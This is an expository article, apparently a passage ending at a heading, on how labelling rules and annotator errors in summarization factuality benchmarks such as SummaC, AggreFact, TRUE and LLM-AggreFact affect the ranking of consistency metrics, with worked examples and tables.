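# Label quality in factuality benchmarks and its effect on metric rankings

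## How a factuality benchmark ranks metrics

Programs that summarize text sometimes write things that the source does not support, such as a swapped name, a changed date or an invented detail. Checking every summary by hand takes too long for most uses, so researchers have built automatic methods that compare a summary with its source and estimate whether the two agree. These methods are usually called metrics, although papers also call them detectors, checkers and fact verifiers.

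A factuality benchmark tests metrics on a set of source documents and summaries of them. Human readers label each summary "consistent" if the source supports everything in it and "inconsistent" otherwise. (Other common words for consistent are factual, faithful, attributable and supported.) Every metric classifies the same summaries, and the one that best reproduces the human labels ranks first.

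This procedure treats the labels as correct. When a label is wrong, the benchmark gives no credit to a metric that judges the example correctly and may give credit to a worse metric that makes the same error as the label. The effect on the ranking depends on which labels are wrong and how the benchmark converts agreement into a score.

### From a document to a label

An invented news item reads, "The town council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the swimming pool. Repairs would have cost £400,000. Councillor Ann Reyes voted against the closure." A summarizer shortens it to "The council voted to close the pool. Ann Reyes backed the decision."

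Three annotators read both texts and judge each sentence of the summary. All three accept the first sentence. Two reject the second, but the third annotator, who has only skimmed the article, accepts it. A labelling rule turns these six judgements into one label. For several datasets in its collection, *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) takes the majority vote on each sentence and counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence passes. Under that rule, the pool summary is inconsistent because most annotators rejected its second sentence.

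The mistake about Ann Reyes is an intrinsic error because it contradicts the source. An extrinsic error adds something that the source does not contain, such as the claim that the pool opened in 1974. The benchmarks count such an addition as an error even if it is true, because they measure agreement with the source. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a summary with correct background information from elsewhere as accurate but inconsistent.

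Factuality benchmarks judge a text against its source rather than against the real world. Honovich and colleagues argue that comparison with a given text is a better-defined task, because a verdict about the real world depends on what the judge knows and believes. Laban and colleagues point to earlier findings that when summarizers departed from the source, the result was mostly false anyway. The convention is unnatural for annotators, since a reader who knows that the pool opened in 1974 has to set that knowledge aside.

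### The main kinds of metric

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, sort metrics into four families.

Entailment metrics use models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts gave such a model the whole document at once and did little better than guessing. Laban and colleagues traced the failure to the length of the input, since the models had been trained on single sentences. Their method, SummaC-ZS, compares every document sentence with every summary sentence, keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and averages the results. In their example, a summary with two supported sentences and an unsupported third gets scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67, compared with 0.985 without the unsupported sentence.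 When the same kind of model was given both texts whole, it assigned the faulty summary a 0.91 probability of entailment.

Question-answering metrics generate questions, answer each one from the document and again from the summary, and compare the answers. For example, the question "How did Ann Reyes vote?" would expose the error about the pool. QuestEval, a well-known example of these metrics, generates questions from both texts.

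Small verifiers can be trained on the checking task itself. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used larger language models to write synthetic training examples. In one of their two procedures, the models split a claim into single facts, write two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined, and write a document around those sentences. A second document, written without one of the sentences, usually no longer supports the claim. A verifier with 770 million parameters was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 older ones. It scored 74.7 on the benchmark introduced in the same paper, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4, and cost less than 1/400 as much to run.

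The last family consists of general language models prompted with the document, the summary and a request for a verdict or rating. These need no special training, but their own knowledge can affect their ratings. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles and versions altered to support a false claim. With the altered articles, GPT-4o-mini rated the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in about 3% of cases. With the unaltered articles, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%. The effect is small, but such ratings directly contradict the definition of consistency.

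### From scores to a ranking

Most metrics return a number, but the labels have only two values, so scores above a threshold count as "consistent" and the rest as "inconsistent". Suppose SummaC-ZS gives the two sentences of the pool summary 0.96 and 0.30, an average of 0.63. The metric then agrees with the annotators, who labeled the summary "inconsistent", if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5.

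Once every summary has a label and a prediction, a confusion matrix counts the four possible combinations. Here is one for an invented test set of 100 summaries, with "consistent" as the positive class:

| | Metric: consistent | Metric: inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: consistent | 72 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Label: inconsistent | 10 (false positives) | 10 (true negatives) | 20 |

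Accuracy is the share of summaries on which metric and label agree, here (72 + 10) / 100 = 0.82. Balanced accuracy averages that share over the two classes. The metric gets 72 of 80 consistent summaries right (the true positive rate, 0.90) and 10 of 20 inconsistent ones (the true negative rate, 0.50), so its balanced accuracy is 0.70. A metric that rated every summary "consistent" would have an accuracy of 0.80 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because their datasets differ greatly in class sizes.

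F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the metric's "consistent" answers that match the label, 72 / 82 = 0.88, and recall is the same as the true positive rate. The formula, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), gives an F1 of 0.89. It does not include true negatives, so F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. With "inconsistent" as the positive class, F1 falls to 0.53. Macro F1 is the average of the two values, 0.71.

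ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, which is one minus the true negative rate, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Suppose three consistent summaries score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The consistent summary scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Balanced accuracy on the same five summaries is 0.58 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.83 with a threshold of 0.7.

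Researchers therefore need to agree on how to set thresholds, but they have not done so. Laban and colleagues tune one for each dataset on separate validation data. *MiniCheck* uses the midpoint of the score range, usually 0.5, for every dataset, on the ground that a verifier should work on new material without adjustment. The choice can change how metrics rank. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested both separate thresholds and a single one on news summaries from the best summarizers of the time. With separate thresholds, the entailment metric SummaC-Conv led with a balanced accuracy of 70.3, and QuestEval had 63.7. With a single threshold, QuestEval led with 70.2 and SummaC-Conv had 61.0, although QuestEval's lead over the other trained metrics was not statistically significant.

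The ranking can also depend on whether the evaluation uses a threshold. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, compared eleven metrics on nine of the datasets in TRUE. By ROC-AUC, which needs no threshold, an entailment model called ANLI came first and the question-answering metric Q² came third. Opitz then set each metric's threshold using the other datasets, as a user with new texts would have to, and measured plain accuracy. Q² came first with 75.0 and ANLI second with 74.0. The labels were the same in both comparisons, so a change in ranking is not in itself a sign of bad labels.

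Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a metric makes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares the language model GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a far cheaper "decision model", on 495 claims. Jev writes no text; it picks an answer from a fixed list and gives a probability. GPT-6 Astra's average balanced accuracy was 73.8 and Jev's was 73.3, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev labeled 23% of the inconsistent claims as consistent, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra.

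### The main collections

Most individual datasets are small and narrow, so researchers usually rank metrics on collections that convert older datasets to the two labels. Four of these collections matter most for studying metrics.

| Collection | Datasets | Texts to classify | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Six: CoGenSumm, XSumFaith, Polytope, FactCC, SummEval, FRANK | News summaries | Balanced accuracy |
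| AggreFact | Nine: all of SummaC's except CoGenSumm, plus Wang'20, CLIFF, Goyal'21, Cao'22 | News summaries | Balanced accuracy |
| TRUE | Eleven: FRANK, SummEval, MNBM, two QAGS sets, BEGIN, Q², DialFact, FEVER, VitaminC, PAWS | Summaries, dialogue, fact verification, paraphrases | ROC-AUC |
| LLM-AggreFact | Eleven: parts of AggreFact (CNN and XSum), two TofuEval sets, WiCE, REVEAL, ClaimVerify, FactCheck-GPT, ExpertQA, LFQA, RAGTruth | Mostly single sentences by language models | Balanced accuracy |

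The collections share datasets, some of them under different names. MNBM in TRUE is the same work as XSumFaith, and the QAGS sets are Wang'20. FRANK, SummEval and XSumFaith appear in three of the four collections, so faulty labels in any one of them can affect all three rankings. While removing duplicates for AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in different datasets, and they decided these cases themselves.

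AggreFact also groups its summaries by the age of the summarizer that wrote them. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the metrics' balanced accuracy was about ten points lower for the newest summarizers than for the oldest. Much of the apparent progress in metrics had come from catching crude errors made by outdated summarizers. LLM-AggreFact keeps only the newest of these summaries and adds text from language models, including answers to questions. It began with ten datasets in the *MiniCheck* paper, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth.

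SummaC and LLM-AggreFact both give every dataset equal weight in the final average. RAGTruth supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact and WiCE supplies only 358, but each accounts for one eleventh of a metric's score. Averaging by dataset and pooling all claims can give quite different results even when the datasets are equal in size. On a sample with 45 claims from each dataset, Do Rosario and Atef measured 73.3 for Jev by averaging and 79.3 by pooling.

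### Benchmarks in use in late 2026

Several well-known leaderboards rank the models that write text and are easily confused with rankings of metrics. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores language models on four tests, one of which concerns answers grounded in a supplied document. The data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Since 2023, the company Vectara has ranked language models by how often they hallucinate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara's original board used the company's own metric, HHEM, as the judge.

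A metric that ranks high among metrics does not necessarily rank summarizers well. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared two metrics with about the same balanced accuracy on a set of dialogue summaries. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement among the summarizers by 12.3 points, and a MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. Across eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs on average, and a newer MiniCheck model misjudged 20%. In these cases, the metric either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. No metric ranked a significantly worse system above a better one.

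LLM-AggreFact has the main public leaderboard for metrics. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, recorded its standings in mid-November 2026. Decision models held the first five places: Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max (79.5), Cloudflare's Clef (79.0), Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and TypeSafe's Jev (78.7 each), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5). Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines the answers of three models, and it scored 79.51, with a 95% interval from 78.47 to 80.53. The top five scores span one point, about half the width of that interval, so the exact order of the leaders carries little information.

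A newer benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, covers claims from long research reports that language models write using web search. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) let the benchmark's labels change over time. A metric that disagrees with a label must supply evidence, and an auditor decides whether to revise the label before scoring.

LLM-AggreFact has no such procedure, and scores on one of its datasets, ExpertQA, have hardly changed in two years. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on it in *MiniCheck*, and the six leading published systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0 and 60.6. Giving the same answer for every claim would score 50. The claims may be unusually hard, or many recorded labels may differ from what a careful check would give, in which case even an excellent metric could not score much higher. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, by LLM-AggreFact's maintainers, describes all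 the datasets as high-quality work by expert annotators, but the scores alone cannot confirm that.

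## Labelling rules that favour one answer

In the swimming-pool example, two of the three annotators rejected a sentence, so the majority vote rejected it too. If only one had rejected it, a majority rule would have labelled the summary "consistent", while a rule that counts any single objection as decisive would have labelled it "inconsistent". The choice of rule would then determine whether a metric got credit for its verdict on that summary, even though the annotators' judgements were the same.

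A one-sided rule requires recorded evidence for one label and assigns the other by default. The most common kind in factuality datasets labels a summary "inconsistent" if anyone has recorded an error in it and "consistent" otherwise. A majority vote treats the labels alike, because with three annotators either label needs two votes. A rule can be tested for one-sidedness by reversing every vote and checking whether the label always reverses too. It does under a majority vote. When a single objection is enough, a summary with one objection out of three is inconsistent, and it is still inconsistent after the reversal, when it has two.

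In practice, an any-vote rule produces too many "inconsistent" labels when annotators object too readily, and too many "consistent" labels when they overlook errors, because an error that nobody recorded looks the same in the data as no error.

### Rules behind the main datasets

In many datasets, the annotators gave ratings, marked words or chose error types, and the builders of the collections later converted these annotations into binary labels. *TRUE* defends the conversion by arguing that most datasets lack finer labels and that many users only want to filter out unfaithful text. The table below gives the conversion rules for six datasets. Laban and colleagues chose the first four rules for SummaC. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, applied the last rule to CLIFF and Goyal'21.

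| Dataset | What annotators recorded | A summary is consistent if |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Three ratings from 1 to 5 | All three ratings are 5 |
| FRANK | Error types, from three crowd workers | A majority found no error |
| XSumFaith | Passages with intrinsic or extrinsic errors | It has neither type of error |
| Polytope | Passages with any of eight error types, from one annotator per summary | It has none of the five "accuracy" errors |
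| CLIFF, Goyal'21 | Words or passages with errors | Every token (word or piece of a word) is factual |

A benchmark's share of inconsistent labels depends on its summaries as well as its labelling rule, so it does not show how strict the rule is. SummEval has the strictest possible cut-off, yet 90.6% of its summaries in SummaC are labelled consistent, compared with 33.2% for FRANK, which uses a more lenient majority rule. Much of the difference arises because FRANK includes output from summarizers trained on XSum, a news dataset with very short, freely worded summaries, and this output contains far more invented content.

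FRANK and XSumFaith also cover some of the same summaries, which allows a more direct comparison. Of the 100 summaries that had opposite labels in different datasets, Tang and colleagues traced 98 to this pair. FRANK's majority rule may explain part of the conflict, but so may the difference in annotators, since FRANK used crowd workers and XSumFaith used trained annotators.

The all-tokens rule labels a summary inconsistent if any of its tokens is wrong, so a small share of wrong tokens can make many summaries inconsistent. In the Goyal'21 test data that Kamoi and colleagues used, 8.8% of the tokens were wrong, but 52.2% of the summaries contained at least one wrong token. For CLIFF's CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the figures were 1.7% and 15.3%. These shares of inconsistent summaries would be higher if errors did not cluster in phrases. A Goyal'21 summary has about 17 tokens, so random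 errors at the same rate would affect 1 − (1 − 0.088)^17, or about 79%, of summaries.

The all-tokens rule is sound as a definition, because one false name is enough to make a summary inconsistent. Its weakness is that if an annotator marks even one word by mistake, the whole summary is labelled inconsistent.

### How votes combine

Suppose three annotators judge each summary independently. A summary is good if a careful, complete check would find no error in it, and bad otherwise. Each annotator reports an error in 5% of good summaries and misses the error in 40% of bad ones.

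Under the any-vote rule, a good summary is labelled consistent only if all three annotators accept it, so the rule flags 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of good summaries. A majority rule flags a good summary only if at least two annotators wrongly flag it, which happens in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% of cases. The any-vote rule does better on bad summaries, because it misses one only if all three annotators do, which happens in 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases. The majority rule misses a bad summary if at least two annotators do, which happens in 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2% of cases.

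| Rule for "inconsistent" | Good summaries flagged | Bad summaries missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single annotator objects | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Any of three objects | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| At least two of three object | 0.7% | 35.2% |
| All three object | 0.01% | 78.4% |

With these error rates, the any-vote rule produces fewer wrong labels than the majority rule if more than about 32% of the summaries are bad, and more if the share is lower. For 900 good summaries and 100 bad ones, the any-vote rule produces about 135 wrong labels and the majority rule about 42. Of the 222 summaries that the any-vote rule labels inconsistent, 128 are good. A metric that classified every summary correctly would have a balanced accuracy of 71 against the any-vote labels and 94 against the majority labels.

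Adding annotators makes the any-vote rule flag more good summaries, because each extra annotator may raise a false alarm. With five annotators, the rule misses only 1% of bad summaries but flags 22.6% of good ones. A majority vote of five makes fewer errors of both kinds than a majority vote of three, but it still misses 31.7% of bad summaries.

These figures hold only if annotators make mistakes independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, every rule would give the single annotator's 5% and 40%. Real annotators fall in between, because some errors are hard for everyone to see and some instructions mislead several people in the same way.

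Annotators sometimes mark consistent sentences as inconsistent. *TofuEval* (2024), a dataset of dialogue summaries, collected two sets of consistency judgements and compared the annotators' written explanations. Most disagreements arose because an annotator had wrongly marked a sentence as inconsistent when the real complaint was something else, such as an incomplete summary or an off-topic sentence. An any-vote rule would have labelled all of these sentences inconsistent. The researchers instead reviewed the judgements against their own definition, without knowing which model had written each summary.

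### Why longer summaries fail more often

When annotators judge sentences separately, a second labelling rule has to combine the sentence labels into one label for the summary. This rule almost always labels the summary inconsistent if any sentence is, so false alarms become more likely as summaries get longer. If an annotator wrongly marks 5% of consistent sentences as inconsistent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a consistent summary of S sentences is 1 − 0.95^S.

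| Rule within each sentence | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 5.0% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| Any of three annotators | 14.3% | 37.0% | 78.5% |
| Majority of three annotators | 0.7% | 2.2% | 7.0% |

The bottom row shows the rule that TRUE uses for several datasets. The majority vote keeps false alarms rare for each sentence, but a ten-sentence summary is still about ten times as likely as a single sentence to contain one.

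The label also depends on whether the annotators' votes are combined before or after the sentence judgements are combined into a verdict on the summary. Suppose three annotators each object to a different sentence in a three-sentence summary. If the majority vote is taken on each sentence first, every sentence passes by two votes to one and the summary is labelled consistent. If each annotator first gives a verdict on the whole summary, all three reject it. SummaC's rule for FRANK labels a summary consistent only if a majority of annotators found no errors in it, so it would label this one inconsistent.

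If long summaries fail more often merely because they give annotators more chances to object, a metric that gives long summaries lower scores will agree with the labels more often than chance, even if it cannot detect errors. LLM-AggreFact largely avoids this problem because most of its items are single sentences.

### Polytope and the meaning of "accuracy"

In the cases so far, the rule passed on or filtered out annotators' mistakes. A rule can also produce wrong labels from correct annotations if it counts something as an inconsistency when it isn't one. Polytope is the clearest example.

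Polytope began as a comparison of summarizers. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, ran ten of them on 150 news articles and asked annotators to mark every faulty passage with one of eight error types. The researchers adapted their scheme from a framework for judging translations, and they grouped five types under the heading "accuracy":

- intrinsic errors
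- extrinsic errors
- a positive statement turned negative, or the reverse
- omission, where a key point is missing
- addition, where the summary includes irrelevant material from the source

A missing sentence is an accuracy error in a translation, because a translation should carry everything over. A summary has to leave out most of its source, and if it leaves out the wrong things, it is a poor summary but not an inconsistent one. An "addition" in this scheme is even further from an inconsistency, because the extra material comes from the source.

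SummaC counted all five types as inconsistencies. Under that rule, the summary "The council voted to close the pool" could be labelled inconsistent for omitting the cost of repairs, even though the article supports every word.

SummaC's rule left just 6.6% of Polytope's summaries with a consistent label. Huang and colleagues counted 4,641 accuracy errors in the dataset, of which 4,178 (90%) were omissions and additions. Of the other 463, 349 came from a single early neural summarizer. Four of the ten summarizers only copy sentences from the article, and the annotators found no accuracy errors in their output except omissions and additions. One of these four, Lead-3, returns the first three sentences of the article unchanged, and the annotators marked 196 omissions and 329 additions in its summaries.

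### Why QuestEval did well on omissions

QuestEval ranked first on these labels, with a balanced accuracy of 70.3. DAE, an entailment metric that checks each grammatical link between words separately, was second with 62.8, and SummaC-Conv was third with 62.7. The way QuestEval works probably explains its lead.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, designed the metric to measure two qualities at once. Its questions about the summary give the precision, which is the average overlap in wording between the answers found in the source and the summary's own. Precision falls when the summary contradicts the source or adds to it. For each of its questions about the source, QuestEval estimates the probability that the summary can answer it. The weighted average of these probabilities is the recall:

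Recall = Σ W(q) × P(the summary answers q) / Σ W(q)

Here q is a question drawn from the source and W(q) is its importance. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, as in F1.

QuestEval's recall falls when a summary leaves something out. Suppose a summary copied word for word from the article has a precision of 1.0 but answers only 30% of the source questions. It scores 0.46. Another summary gets a fifth of its facts wrong, for a precision of 0.8, but covers more of the article, for a recall of 0.6. It scores 0.69, well above the consistent summary. Laban and colleagues weighted every question equally because the learned weights had lowered the metric's performance on their validation data. In their version, leaving out a trivial detail lowers recall as much as leaving out the main event.

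In Scialom and colleagues' own tests on SummEval, the precision part of QuestEval alone had a correlation of 46.5 with human ratings of consistency, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Adding recall with equal weights lowered this to 43.7 but raised the correlation with ratings of relevance, meaning how well a summary selects the important content, from 22.2 to 37.5. QuestEval is a reasonable metric of overall quality, which SummaC's Polytope labels came close to measuring.

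This explanation accounts for omissions better than additions. Adding extra material from the source to a summary lowers neither precision nor recall, so QuestEval had no obvious advantage on summaries whose only fault was an addition.

### What happened after the relabelling

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) corrected the rule in *QAFactEval* by relabeling summaries with omissions and additions as consistent, and tested metrics on SummaC's Polytope test set. Tang and colleagues made the same change for AggreFact and reported results separately by the age of the summarizer. The last column below covers the 450 test summaries from the oldest systems. FactCC is a classifier trained on artificially corrupted summaries, and QAFactEval is a question-answering metric that asks questions only about the summary.

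| Metric | SummaC labels | Relabeled by Fabbri and colleagues | Relabeled by Tang and colleagues, older systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 70.3 | 73.1 | 68.7 |
| DAE | 62.8 | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.7 | 76.0 | 79.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 62.0 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| FactCC | 61.0 | 80.2 | not tested |
| QAFactEval | not tested | 79.8 | 82.4 |

Among the five metrics that both Laban and colleagues and Fabbri and colleagues tested, QuestEval fell from first place to last. Eight of the ten possible pairs changed order. The reversals among the other four metrics mean little, because their original scores were within two points of each other. QuestEval's fall was much larger, from a 7.5-point lead to 8.4 points behind the best of the five.

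The AggreFact figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison. SummaC set one threshold per metric for the whole of Polytope, while Tang and colleagues set a separate one for each age group of summarizers and used a version of DAE trained on human annotations. The 450 summaries are also only part of the test set of 634. Of the other two groups, one is far too small to be informative, and in the other, which has 150 summaries, QuestEval came fourth of five.

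Fabbri and colleagues used the full test set and one threshold per dataset, as SummaC had. But they reran the metrics, and some scores changed even where the labels had not. DAE's score on FRANK, for example, rose from 61.7 to 81.0, so its rise on Polytope may be partly due to the rerun. On the five datasets with unchanged labels, neither SummaC-ZS nor SummaC-Conv scored higher in the rerun, but on Polytope they gained 19.5 and 13.3 points. QuestEval scored slightly lower on all five and gained only 2.8 points on Polytope. The new labels are therefore the most likely reason both entailment metrics overtook QuestEval there.

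Relabelling every omission as consistent may have gone slightly too far. If an article says that the council will close the pool unless a buyer comes forward, a summary that leaves out the condition is misleading. Huang and colleagues allowed for omissions that change the meaning of a text, and a blanket correction labels those summaries consistent too. Fabbri and colleagues justified the relabelling by noting that the affected summaries were largely copied from the source. Such summaries should rarely distort its meaning, though they can.

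The original rule had little effect on SummaC's overall ranking. Polytope was one of six equally weighted datasets, and QuestEval came third overall, behind the two SummaC metrics. If Polytope is left out of the average, all eight metrics keep their places. However, anyone who used the Polytope column to choose a metric would have been badly misled.

### Cut-offs on rating scales

Ratings also need a labelling rule to determine which scores count as consistent. SummaC labels a SummEval summary consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5. This fits the definition of consistency if a 4 means that the annotator found a small error, but less well if the annotator found nothing wrong and hesitated to give full marks.

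*SummEval* (2020) asked annotators to consider whether the summary reproduces all facts accurately and makes nothing up. A hurried annotator could read "all facts" as requiring completeness and mark a summary down for an omission, which would repeat the Polytope problem in the ratings.

*DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) collected 14 summaries for each of 100 chat conversations, and three students rated each of the 1,400 summaries from 1 to 5. When two students agreed and the third did not, *DialSummEval* discarded the third rating as noise and averaged the rest. This removed 840 of the 4,200 consistency ratings, one from each of 60% of the summaries. A summary rated 5, 5 and 2 would therefore average 5, the highest possible score. SummaC's rule, applied to the original three ratings, would label the same summary inconsistent.

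*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) applied SummaC's procedure to DialSummEval and tested a range of metrics, including prompted language models. It also reported how often each metric classified summaries as "consistent" at different average ratings. The results for three of the language models are below. The paper does not give the number of summaries in each band, but it can be calculated from the percentages.

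| Average rating | Summaries | PaLM2 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 61 | 78.7% | 24.6% | 9.8% |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 220 | 93.6% | 45.9% | 18.2% |
| 3.5 to 4.0 | 212 | 97.2% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 444 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 36.5% |
| 4.5 to 5.0 | 190 | 95.8% | 87.9% | 42.6% |

In the middle of the scale, where the annotators were undecided, GPT-4 labels about half of the summaries consistent, PaLM2 nearly all of them, and Bard only a minority. Any cut-off therefore favours some metrics over others. The largest band, from 4.0 to 4.5, matters most. A strict cut-off labels all 444 of its summaries inconsistent, despite their high average ratings.

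Readers can also use the percentages to calculate balanced accuracy under other cut-offs. The three models answer yes or no directly, so their answers stay the same when the labels change. Metrics with a tuned threshold would need retuning.

| Consistent if the average is above | PaLM2 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 55.6 | 68.3 | 59.7 |
| 4.0 | 60.8 | 74.8 | 61.7 |
| 3.5 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 60.8 |

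The first row nearly reproduces the published scores of 55.6, 68.4 and 59.5. GPT-4 leads the three models under every cut-off, but Bard beats PaLM2 by four points under the strictest cut-off and loses by four under the most lenient. Without any cut-off, PaLM2 is clearly ahead of Bard, as its answers had a correlation of 0.57 with the average ratings, compared with 0.26 for Bard's.

Laban and colleagues concluded from DialSummEval that benchmarks should not use rating scales for consistency, because nobody can say exactly what separates one rating from the next. They prefer to have annotators look for errors, and to label a summary inconsistent if an annotator finds any inconsistency and consistent otherwise. This removes the need for an arbitrary cut-off on a rating scale and gives each inconsistent label a reason that others can check. But the rule is one-sided, because a consistent label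 is only as reliable as the annotators' search for errors.

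## Errors that annotators miss

If all three annotators had skimmed the article about the swimming pool, none would have objected to "Ann Reyes backed the decision", and the summary would have entered the benchmark as consistent. Labels are incomplete when some summaries count as consistent only because nobody recorded their errors. These mistakes always label an inconsistent summary as consistent, so they lower the scores of metrics that detect the errors annotators missed.

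### Why consistency is hard to confirm

An annotator who finds an error can point to it. Two short quotations, one from the summary and one from the article, show the error in the pool summary, and anyone can check them in seconds. A "consistent" label comes with no such evidence. To check it, a reviewer has to compare every claim in the summary with the whole source again, which is slow. Laban and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 minutes of annotator time for each example in FRANK.

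Suppose that 300 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, and an annotator misses 40% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The annotator then flags 180 bad summaries and 35 good ones, and accepts the remaining 785, of which 120 contain an error. A reviewer can remove the 35 false alarms by reading 215 short notes about particular passages. To find the 120 missed summaries, the reviewer has to check all 785 against their sources.

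The share of consistent labels that hide an error is

b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

where b is the share of summaries that contain an error, m is the share of those that annotators miss, and f is the share of good summaries that they wrongly flag. In the example it is 0.12 / 0.785, or 15%. If only 5% of the summaries contained an error, the same annotator would produce a hidden error in only about 2% of the consistent labels.

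### StorySumm's three protocols

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how much ordinary annotation misses by having different people check the same summaries in different ways. Three language models each summarized 32 short stories by amateur writers on Reddit, producing 96 summaries. The stories average 767 words and the summaries 139. Errors in summaries of fiction are easy to overlook because so much of a story is implied. In one story, the narrator keeps repeating that a woman's heart is his, then cuts it out and eats it near the end. The first group of annotators missed the error in a summary that described him as dreaming of finding love.

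The researchers first compared four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, with four freelancers from the hiring site Upwork. Each group judged whole summaries, and a summary counted as consistent if at least three of the four annotators accepted it. The MTurk group rated 97% of the summaries consistent and the Upwork group 64%. When the researchers did the same task, they accepted 45%. These figures appear to cover only the 33 summaries set aside for trying out methods, since the researchers accepted 55% of the full set. Even with so few summaries, the gap between the groups is very large, and the researchers advised against using MTurk for this kind of work.

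They then applied three protocols to all 96 summaries.

In the sentence-level protocol, three Upwork workers who had passed a short test judged every sentence and wrote a reason for each objection. They could set aside general commentary, such as a remark about the story's theme. A summary counted as inconsistent if at least two workers objected to the same sentence. This left 61 consistent summaries, or 63.5%.

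In the expert protocol, three of the authors each gave one verdict on each whole summary without seeing any other labels. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. They discussed the rest until they agreed, and accepted 53 summaries. The whole process took about ten hours.

The third protocol used GPT-4 to suggest possible inconsistencies. The prompt required at least one suggestion, even if the summary seemed correct. Three new Upwork workers explained in writing why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion, then judged the summary. They accepted only 31 summaries.

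Subbiah and colleagues merged the results, counting a summary as inconsistent if either the sentence-level workers or the experts had rejected it. They reviewed the objections from the GPT-4-assisted protocol before adding them and, judging by the published counts, dismissed 15 of its 65 rejections. The merged set has 60 inconsistent summaries and 36 consistent ones, so the consistent share fell from 63.5% to 37.5%. Of the 61 summaries that the sentence-level workers had accepted, 25 turned out to contain an error. The experts had caught 19 of these, and only the GPT-4-assisted workers had caught the other six.

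The table shows which protocols rejected each of the 60 summaries. The rows for pairs of protocols follow from the published totals.

| Rejected by | Summaries |
|---|---|
| All three protocols | 20 |
| Experts and GPT-4-assisted workers | 15 |
| Sentence-level and GPT-4-assisted workers | 9 |
| Sentence-level workers and experts | 4 |
| GPT-4-assisted workers only | 6 |
| Experts only | 4 |
| Sentence-level workers only | 2 |

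The sentence-level workers found 35 of the 60 errors, the experts 43 and the GPT-4-assisted workers 50. The errors that all three groups caught were mostly about central events. Those that at least one group missed were often small. Only the GPT-4-assisted workers noticed that a summary said a man rejects and insults a woman, when in the story he rejects her and his husband insults her. Only the experts objected to a summary that named a stray terrier Tomorrow. The dog believes this is its name, but the reader can tell that it misunderstood someone saying "I'll see you tomorrow". Only the sentence-level workers caught a summary that used both male and female pronouns for a male narrator.

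Subbiah and colleagues write that the sentence-level protocol found only two thirds of the errors. The figure of 35 of 60 (58%) can differ from this because it is a share of summaries with at least one error, and a summary can contain several errors.

The problem was not visible in the sentence-level labels themselves. Their Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among three or more annotators, was 0.85, close to the maximum of 1. But annotators who miss the same detail also agree with each other. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides another example. Its trained annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed, so roughly one in nine of the labels they agreed on was wrong.

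### How many errors remain

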